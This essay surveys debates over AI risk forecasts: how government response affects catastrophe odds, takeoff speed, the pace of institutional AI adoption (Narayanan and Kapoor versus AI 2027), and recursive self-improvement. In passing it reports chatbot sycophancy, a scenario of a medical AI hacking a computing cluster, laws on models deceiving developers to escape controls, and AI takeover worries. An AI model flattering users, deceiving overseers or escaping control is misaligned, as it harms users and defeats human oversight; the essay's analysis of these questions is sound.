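A forecast can also change how people respond. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the chance of action is always twice the published probability of disaster, up to certainty. If experts publish 50%, action is certain and the true risk falls to 5%. If they publish 5%, action is unlikely and the true risk is about 45%. Publishing either forecast makes it wrong. But a forecast of about 26% makes action 53% likely, which leaves a risk of about 26%. A commenter on the essay explained that an accurate forecast always exists if the outcome responds smoothly to the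 published one. The effect of forecasts on behavior is therefore a poor excuse for inaccuracy, though an expert who cares more about preventing the disaster than about accuracy would still do better to publish 50%.

People who expect catastrophe mainly reply that there may be too little time to act. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a "takeoff". Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguish fast takeoffs, which last days, weeks or months, from slow ones, which last years or decades. To see how much speed matters, suppose that governments have an even chance of acting effectively within any two-year period after the danger becomes plain, and keep the other numbers the same.

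| Time available | Chance of action | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 97% | 6% |
| 4.6 years | 80% | 14% |
| 2 years | 50% | 28% |
| 6 months | 16% | 43% |
| 1 month | 3% | 49% |

If people had ten years to react, a forecaster who ignored their response would overstate the risk about eightfold, but with only one month this sleepwalk bias would hardly matter. The time to react begins when people recognise the danger, which may be long before takeoff starts. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave people far more time if it followed five years of alarming incidents than if it surprised everyone.

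Some proponents also doubt that time would help much. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people are not prepared to take full advantage of alarming events. When an AI behaves in a way nobody intended, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The page's example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, which remained a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. This objection challenges the example's assumption that determined action would leave only a 5% chance of disaster. If even determined action left a 30% chance, the overall forecast would be 34% at the same 80% chance of action, and could not fall below 30% however alert governments were.

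### What Barnett expected governments to do

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, accused the AI-safety community of making the mistake Schubert described. Barnett called it "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He argued that in many of the community's stories about the future, society misses the danger until too late or does little about it, unless researchers from the community intervene dramatically.

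The assumption was usually unspoken, but Barnett found it stated openly in a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn. In it, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets such events as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had objected at the time that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to worse ones. AI is new and poorly understood, and it becomes more powerful every year, so he expected a much stronger reaction.

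Barnett traced the assumption partly to Yudkowsky, who in a 2011 debate described a small team in a basement building an AI that could reprogram itself. If AI develops like that, it has no large effects on the world until the very end, and governments have nothing to react to. Yudkowsky also argued in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that makes it common knowledge that the time to act has come. But by late 2023, hundreds of millions of people had seen what language models could do. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and Congress had held hearings on the risks, while AI's economic effects were still tiny. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the basement story was about how few new ideas AGI might need, not a forecast of who would build it.

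Barnett predicted broad safety regulation that would become stricter as AI became more capable. He gave three reasons: people think ahead and often listen to experts, capabilities would rise visibly over years, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also made a testable forecast, giving a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as tests in simulated environments or a second model acting as a lie detector. He raised the range to 75–94% if transformative AI arrived before then.

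He still worried that legislators would act hastily and badly, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around copy protection even when doing so infringed no copyright. So he wanted the community to put less effort into raising public alarm and more into improving regulation and working on problems that others would probably neglect, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

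A commenter called JWS strongly agreed with Barnett's post and offered a sociological explanation for the oversight. JWS wrote that many rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area were libertarians who expected little from governments, that the community habitually avoided politics, and that people who expected a very sudden takeoff thought politics could not matter. JWS also complained that many of the community's models of AI progress could not represent a society that reacts by slowing that progress down.

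Others objected that people from the AI-safety community had worked hard to bring about these government actions. If so, a forecaster who counts on society to react while advising the community to campaign less may remove part of what caused the reaction. Barnett thought the timing suggested that impressive language models were the main cause. China offers a partial test, since worry about AI catastrophe had less influence there. It regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to test their models' outputs. The European Union had also begun its AI Act before such worries became widespread. Governments apparently regulate new technology without prompting from rationalists, though the rules they choose may have little to do with catastrophe. One commenter who made this point still thought the community had clearly influenced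 important parts of Biden's order.

Other critics accepted that governments were paying attention but were not much reassured. One said that little short of halting AI development would make him much less alarmed, because developers lacked the understanding that engineers normally have before they deploy something dangerous. This disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Two people who agree about how governments behave will still disagree about whether moderate regulation is reassuring if one thinks alignment is fairly easy and the other thinks it is nearly impossible.

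Barnett's forecast of attention has since held up better than his forecast of regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July stressed private-sector innovation. Federal policy became more permissive as models became far more capable, whereas Barnett expected it to tighten steadily. Regulation did advance elsewhere. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report certain dangerous cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. That is close to Barnett's subject, but a duty to report deception is weaker than a duty to look for it. Congress had imposed no such duty by October 2026, though his deadline was still more than eight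 years away.

Attention has continued to grow. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post by someone with more than 15 years' experience of the subject, says concern has spread very fast since the start of that year and argues that fairly mild incidents may be enough to prompt political action. If that is right, Barnett may have been wrong mainly about the path of the response, which would come in bursts separated by long periods of inaction. That would still be a serious mistake if a takeoff happened during one of those inactive periods.

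### The record of predicted apocalypses

Schubert and Barnett think people respond to real dangers. In April 2026 the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor argued more harshly, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, that Western societies have a standing appetite for stories in which technology destroys civilisation and that AI is merely the latest subject.

He dates the appetite to the First World War. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly every thinker feared that the next war would end civilisation, and in 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that aircraft would destroy it. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

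Landau-Taylor argues that the popular scares follow a similar course. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds. Journalists, activists and novelists spread this prediction and drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, people lose interest, though usually nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the crucial error is moving from the claim that a catastrophe is possible to the claim that it will come soon, and that elaborate models and collections of expert forecasts help to disguise this step.

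This history is weak evidence that AI is safe. If one of these technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write the essay, so anyone who counts past apocalypses will count zero, however dangerous the technologies were. Eight escapes are also too few to show much. If each of the eight fears since 1918 had carried an independent 31% chance of ending civilisation, humanity would still have had about a one in twenty chance of escaping them all.

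Several of the eight were never really tested. Fears about fallout and nuclear winter concern the effects of a large nuclear war, which has never happened. Others may be warnings that worked. Landau-Taylor says that the normal operation of industry solved pollution, but he also reports that most wealthy countries required the necessary improvements in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Schubert would call these disasters that people averted. They support his view, but they don't show that the people who raised the alarm were foolish.

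The essay's argument is stronger for predicted disasters that would have left survivors. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and activists later predicted that the sea would flood major cities by 2015. Survivors would have recorded these events, so the fact that they didn't happen counts against the methods behind the predictions and gives readers good reason to distrust vivid scenarios with dates. Landau-Taylor notes that the more careful AI forecasters hedge their dates and that Yudkowsky avoids giving any, but he regards this partly as a way to avoid ever being publicly wrong.

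He also concedes that people should judge each prediction's reasoning on its technical merits. He says that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but the essay offers no analysis of current AI systems to support this. Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), goes further and treats warnings about AI as more interesting for the ancient anxieties they express than as a basis for policy. Those anxieties may explain why people find the warnings gripping, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI system will escape its developers' control.

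Schubert considered predictions that make a disaster less likely, but a warning may make one more likely if it also leads ambitious people to believe that something immensely powerful is within reach. Landau-Taylor says in his history that Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the companies now building the most advanced AI.

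### Covid-19 as evidence for both sides

The coronavirus pandemic showed how governments responded to a danger that experts had predicted for years. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI-safety researcher at DeepMind, used it in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* to question the hope that a gradual takeoff would give institutions time to cope. She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

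Krakovna argued from the response to Covid-19 that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. A slow takeoff should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a serious problem. She argued that governments had all three opportunities with Covid-19 and mostly wasted them. They had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt those lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

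Rohin Shah, who wrote the field's *Alignment Newsletter*, accepted that there had probably been widespread institutional failure but doubted that it would carry over to AI. Most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March, which was too slow for an exponentially spreading virus but would be quick enough for an AI takeoff lasting years. He also expected the underlying causes of misalignment to change little as AI systems improved, so developers could study them in weaker models. He noted that people had cut deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. A crude analogy suggests that humanity would suffer badly from AI but avoid extinction, though Shah didn't put much trust in it.

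Another commenter thought that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff because the virus had appeared suddenly, whereas a gradual rise in AI would be obvious to everyone. Krakovna answered that the scramble of early 2020 was most like a takeoff lasting months, and that the years of neglected preparation before it were the better comparison for a slow takeoff. This seems right, and it separates the ability to react to visible harm from the ability to prepare for predicted harm. Governments did far more once hospitals were filling up than when the threat was only a forecast. Waiting for visible harm is tolerable only if the early harm is limited and there is still time to prevent the rest.

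Krakovna later reviewed her essay and mostly stood by it. Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because the government did not want to cancel Christmas, and several countries had banned travel to keep out Omicron after it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers like those they have faced. By that reasoning, small AI disasters could prepare governments for a larger one of the same kind.

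More recent assessments suggest that such learning fades. *Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons* (Posta, 2026) summarises a discussion in which risk specialists concluded that the virus exposed entrenched failures, even though it may have been new itself. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026), an expert on warnings says that the world is already forgetting, and that bureaucracy and political pressure could weaken early alerts about threats such as bird flu.

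The pandemic is also only one case. Readers of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a post sceptical that governments would respond well to early AI disasters, suggested the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the taboo against chemical weapons as cases where governments did better. Wilkinson (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, finds that lasting international rules have more often followed failure than foresight. The Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. These examples support Schubert's view that people act under pressure, but in each the pressure came from a disaster that had already happened.

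A commenter on Krakovna's essay expected some AI companies to be as careful as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others to lack the political will. New Zealand's precautions protected New Zealanders even while other countries did badly. A careful AI company's precautions might not protect it if a careless competitor built a system that nobody could control. If five companies must all act to bring the risk down to 5%, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five act is only 33%. The overall forecast then rises from 14% to 35%.

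## How fast institutions take up AI

Governments and companies respond to AI as a danger, but they also decide how quickly to use it. In April 2025, two groups published nearly opposite forecasts of how fast institutions would adopt AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that over the next decade superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander is a doctor and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers. With Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, they wrote a detailed story in which superintelligence emerges largely inside one company's laboratory and people soon give AI systems more and more autonomy. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI-safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much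 detail. He thought specific claims were worth working through even though they are less likely to be true than vague ones. They didn't mean every detail as a forecast, but the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

Twelve days later, by coincidence, Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, published their alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually and under human control. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They intend this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. They attach no probabilities to the prediction, though they say it is their median outcome.

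### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. In early adoption, people and firms start to use the products. In adaptation, they change their working practices, organisations, laws and norms to get the full benefit. Diffusion covers the last two stages. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some reasons why it takes time.

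| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models are capable but unreliable, and the last steps to a working product are hard |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
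| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Some of the delay comes from turning a capable model into a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that benchmarks are a good guide to usefulness, because the tasks that are easiest to turn into a benchmark tend to be the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests whether people can remember and apply legal knowledge, which language models do well. A product may also need knowledge that a firm keeps secret or that its staff have never written down.

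Safety concerns slow adoption further wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because each improved version had to drive on real roads to collect data for the next, and nobody could safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road at once. Regulation often requires this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, for example, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

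Reorganising work probably takes longest. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Radiology is a more recent case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains, and he doesn't attribute the growth to any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Rising demand for scans could also explain some of the growth, but Hinton's advice was clearly bad, and he was wrong about hospitals at least as much as about software.

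### The essay's evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. According to AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time, they and two colleagues found 47 real uses in 387 news articles, competition descriptions and reports. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in such areas lags decades behind innovation, largely for reasons of safety.

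This is good evidence of which methods agencies use, but weaker evidence of why they use them. If nobody can predict a person's future well from the available records, a complex model has little advantage over a regression, and an agency that keeps the regression isn't necessarily slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suspected that such software worked less well than its sellers claimed, which makes this explanation more plausible.

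Their medical example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example clearly shows how a good test score can mislead, but it is odd evidence for slow adoption, because hospitals were evidently using the tool before its weaknesses became widely known.

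The tool has since improved but is still hard to use. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a preprint on clinical AI, discusses a 2026 trial of the second version at several hospitals. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new version rates the patient with sepsis as higher risk 82–92% of the time, yet only 13–26% of its alerts are correct. Both figures can be true because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the tool catches 16 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 980. It then produces 114 alerts, of which 98 are false. The hospital has to decide who checks these alerts and what else those people will stop doing, which is the kind of reorganisation Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take years.

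The essay's best-known numbers come from an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both figures are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI makes an hour of work with AI 25% more productive. Even if the gain per hour were twice as large, the estimate would still be below 2 percentage points.

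People who think adoption is fast point out that generative AI reached that 40% within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, replies that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and that a survey of adults leaves out businesses that build AI into their own software. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies, but also that adoption has been speeding up for technologies in general. AI may therefore have spread quickly partly because nearly everyone already had a phone and an internet connection. Adoption looks fast when measured by the number of users,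 but hours of use seem a better guide to economic change, and by that measure AI was still small in 2024.

### Who has to adopt AI

Alexander answered the essay for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. His main example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

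He also argues that language models can spread without going through institutions. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot, as Alexander says he and a growing number of his colleagues do. He cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Among legal professionals, 79% used AI, up from 19% a year earlier.

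The figures for doctors and lawyers need particular care because the AI Futures Project doesn't give the sample or question wording for either. In reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in it used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That survey and the one with the 76% figure are very unlikely to be measuring the same thing. A doctor who once looked something up might count as a user in one but not the other.

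The legal figure implies that about three-quarters of the lawyers who weren't using AI started within a year. This could happen with a cheap tool that needs no installation, but a change in who answered the survey or in what counted as use would produce the same jump. Neither survey is good evidence that professionals are handing their judgement over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation give doctors strong reasons not to.

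Alexander's most important reply on catastrophe is that the argument for it doesn't depend on most institutions adopting AI quickly. *AI 2027* requires rapid adoption by only three groups: AI companies, governments (particularly politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, ahead of the scenario's forecast of late 2026. Alexander accepts that industrial uses face higher barriers, especially where they require robots and rebuilt factories.

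Studies of courts and hospitals are relevant to when AI will transform medicine or law, where the average user matters most. They provide very little evidence about whether a few AI companies can automate their own research. *AI 2027* considers institutions and judges most of them unimportant to the outcome. This is a stronger claim than omitting them would imply, and critics can challenge it directly.

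That claim is probably weakest for government. A contract shows only that the military intends to use AI, and an official who drafts a memo with a chatbot has not given it any authority. Alexander replies that hours of use are a poor measure of influence, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He notes that four popular models, when asked how to calculate tariffs, recommended the method apparently used for President Trump's tariffs of April 2025. The government denied using AI. If it did, one short session affected world trade, but somebody with the power to impose tariffs still had to accept the answer.

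Organisations that adopt AI boldly could also force cautious ones to follow. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman imagines start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, outcompeting everyone else. The larger their advantage, the sooner this would happen. Suppose firms that rely heavily on AI begin with 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 30% a year. They would take half the market in about 11 years, or in just over four if the ratio doubled every year. Competition can therefore shorten adoption from decades to years where AI gives a large advantage and newcomers are free to enter. Its effect is much weaker in medicine, where newcomers need licences, and almost absent in the courts, which have no competitors.

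### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate about speed "surreal" because the two sides disagree even about what is happening now. They distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to curiosity. They say that a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

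They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, one that reasons at length before it answers, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used such a model on any given day. This supports their distinction, but the use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which counts against them a little. Much of the barrier had been a menu that users had to understand. OpenAI removed it with one product update, but a product update can't remove institutional barriers such as liability law.

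The best regular evidence on companies comes from a large U.S. Census Bureau survey of American businesses. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20–23% expected to be using it within six months. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Earlier figures therefore aren't comparable, and joining the two series would make the broader question look like a sudden rise in adoption.

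Firms' plans imply slower growth in AI use than the recent trend does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, measured by the old survey question. At that rate, the share would rise from 18% to just over half in two years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025 and 22% expected to be using it within six months. If the share kept rising by four points every six months, it would reach half in about four years. Firms' plans seem somewhat reliable, since the share that planned in early 2025 to use AI by the middle of that year was close to the share that did.

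Even the slower path takes years rather than decades, which favours the AI Futures Project on early adoption. But the survey counts a firm as a user if it used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, so it doesn't distinguish a company that has rebuilt itself around AI from one where a manager occasionally uses it to draft an advertisement. The survey measures the third of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, while their prediction that the process will take decades rests mainly on the fourth.

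Large firms are more likely to use AI. The 18% of firms that reported using it account for 32% of employment, so firms with about two thirds of the workforce reported no use at all, which favours the view that adoption is slow. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with figures up to August 2026, shows use rising steadily with firm size, from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. This counts slightly against the idea that bureaucracy slows adoption, because large firms usually have more of it. However, they also have more departments, and a firm counts as using AI if even one department does.

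The clearest support for Alexander comes from comparing firms with the people who work in them. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, while firms that said they used any AI accounted for 32% of employment. Even if every employee of those firms used it, 9 of the 41 percentage points would have to be people who work elsewhere. If only 60% of those employees did, people elsewhere would make up about 22 points, more than half of all users. These figures are rough, because the two surveys cover somewhat different populations and the survey of firms leaves out government workers and the self-employed. They still suggest that many people use AI at work before their employer has adopted it, or at least before managers acknowledge it.

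Software is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they wrote that products still need a great deal of hand-written code, which can run to a million lines in a social media recommendation system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this is already out of date. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has reportedly written about 90% of its own code. If that is typical, AI is shortening the innovation stage itself.

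Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster change elsewhere, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the bottlenecks often come from regulation and other outside constraints. In law, they expect competition to absorb some of the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

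*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and gives no reason to think AI resembles electricity.

### Worldviews and tests

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more data will settle the dispute, because they saw each side become more certain as evidence about diffusion accumulated. They describe both positions as worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence and predictions support one another, so people committed to one find the other hard to understand. For instance, the *AI 2027* forecasters like to ask them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025, the forecasters ask about 2035 or 2045 and regard the lack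 of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the forecasters' worldview, because political and institutional choices could lead to very different futures.

They felt that Alexander's reply mostly talked past them for the same reason. He treats recursive self-improvement as the main point of disagreement, but they had barely mentioned it because they believe the important limits lie outside the AI system. They chose moderated conversations over a point-by-point reply, and those conversations helped produce the joint statement of November 2025.

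Kokotajlo's record gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about detailed social forecasts. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, which made him well known in the AI-safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. It is only one essay by one forecaster, but it is a direct test of the charge that people in this community understand machines better than societies.

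But an appeal to worldviews can also protect a theory from evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change support for their thesis, because it is about how fast AI has an impact rather than how fast its capabilities improve. This is consistent, but they still need to say what impact, and by when, would show that they were wrong. The AI Futures Project could not get a timeline from them, but guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electrification that they thought AI might remain a normal technology for 50 to 100 years.

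The four stages suggest a test. If adaptation takes decades, economic indicators should move slowly even while surveys show more and more people using AI. A large rise in productivity within a few years, in hospitals and other heavily regulated workplaces as well as in software, would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Continued slowness in hospitals would be much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*. It would be stronger evidence against *AI 2027* if AI companies used their own best models heavily for several years and their research hardly sped up.

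## Whether AI that improves AI escapes those limits

AI companies face few of the barriers that slow hospitals and courts, and much of the work they want to automate is their own. If they can automate AI research, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to what follows. This is why recursive self-improvement keeps coming up in the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor.

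Two researchers at METR (2026) compared definitions of recursive self-improvement and found that some writers mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, or a process that runs without people. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already happened. Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who uses the strictest definition, gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

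### The debate of 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether a single project could improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world economy. They debated this on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both then wrote.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange of posts begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to keep the tools to itself, improve them repeatedly, and then take over much of the economy. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe this. He compared UberTool with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that his team could use computer tools to build better ones. The team invented much of what office workers now use, but it never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson explained this by arguing that progress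 comes from a great many innovations spread across firms that trade with one another and copy what works, so a project that cuts itself off loses most of them.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could redesign itself would break this pattern. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would use that better thinking to make the next improvement. He later tried to put the argument in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

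Each of them looks partly right so far. Language models now do some of the work of building their successors, but they do it inside several rival companies that hire from one another, publish some of their methods and depend on the same few chip suppliers. This is much closer to Hanson's economy than to UberTool. One company could still gain a large lead if its models improved fast enough, and outsiders might not notice at first.

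### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lack of intelligence is the main limit. Narayanan explained why in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as an example. New treatments need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients, and no amount of computation in a laboratory can replace them.

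Progress is also limited by the need for data that only real use can supply. Self-driving cars had to drive on real roads to improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that learning about societies will also require real-world experience. Using AI to advance economics or public policy would probably require experiments on people or organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not allow such experiments to grow quickly.

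Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether more AI research means more progress. The number of papers has been doubling in under two years, but researchers have tended to cluster around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the last decade they have built on one design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. AI systems that produced ten times as many papers might make this worse, though they might also make unfashionable ideas easier to explore.

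In the keynote, Narayanan separates four things that he thinks people confuse: AI that improves AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. A company that claims recursive self-improvement might have a language model that suggests changes to the next model, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a kind of automatic tuning researchers have used for years. Alternatively, the company might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He expects AI to do well where a computer can check the result, such as making models faster, and to lag in creative work, which nobody knows how to test properly. He offers his explanation of that lag as a set of hypotheses.

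He also argues that people are limited mostly by their learning and tools, and only slightly by their biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too, and the relevant comparison is between people with AI and AI alone. This argument holds only while the person still contributes something. In chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far ahead, a human partner now adds very little.

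The AI Futures Project replies that slow learning is a weakness of current AI systems and could disappear. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. The forecasters attribute the gap between teenagers and self-driving cars to data efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from each example. They see no reason for AI to remain worse than people at this, or to stop improving once it is as good. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, so a more efficient learner could pick up a lot of social knowledge without formal experiments.

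The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has had about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. It is still a good reply to the claim about data, because nobody has shown where the limit lies. It is a much weaker reply to the example of clinical trials, because finding out whether a drug lengthens life takes years, however clever the scientist who reads the results. But clinical trials have little to do with whether AI can improve AI, since most of that work happens on computers. The outside limits therefore seem to be a stronger objection to the idea that self-improvement leads quickly to superhuman medicine or government than to the idea that it speeds up AI research.

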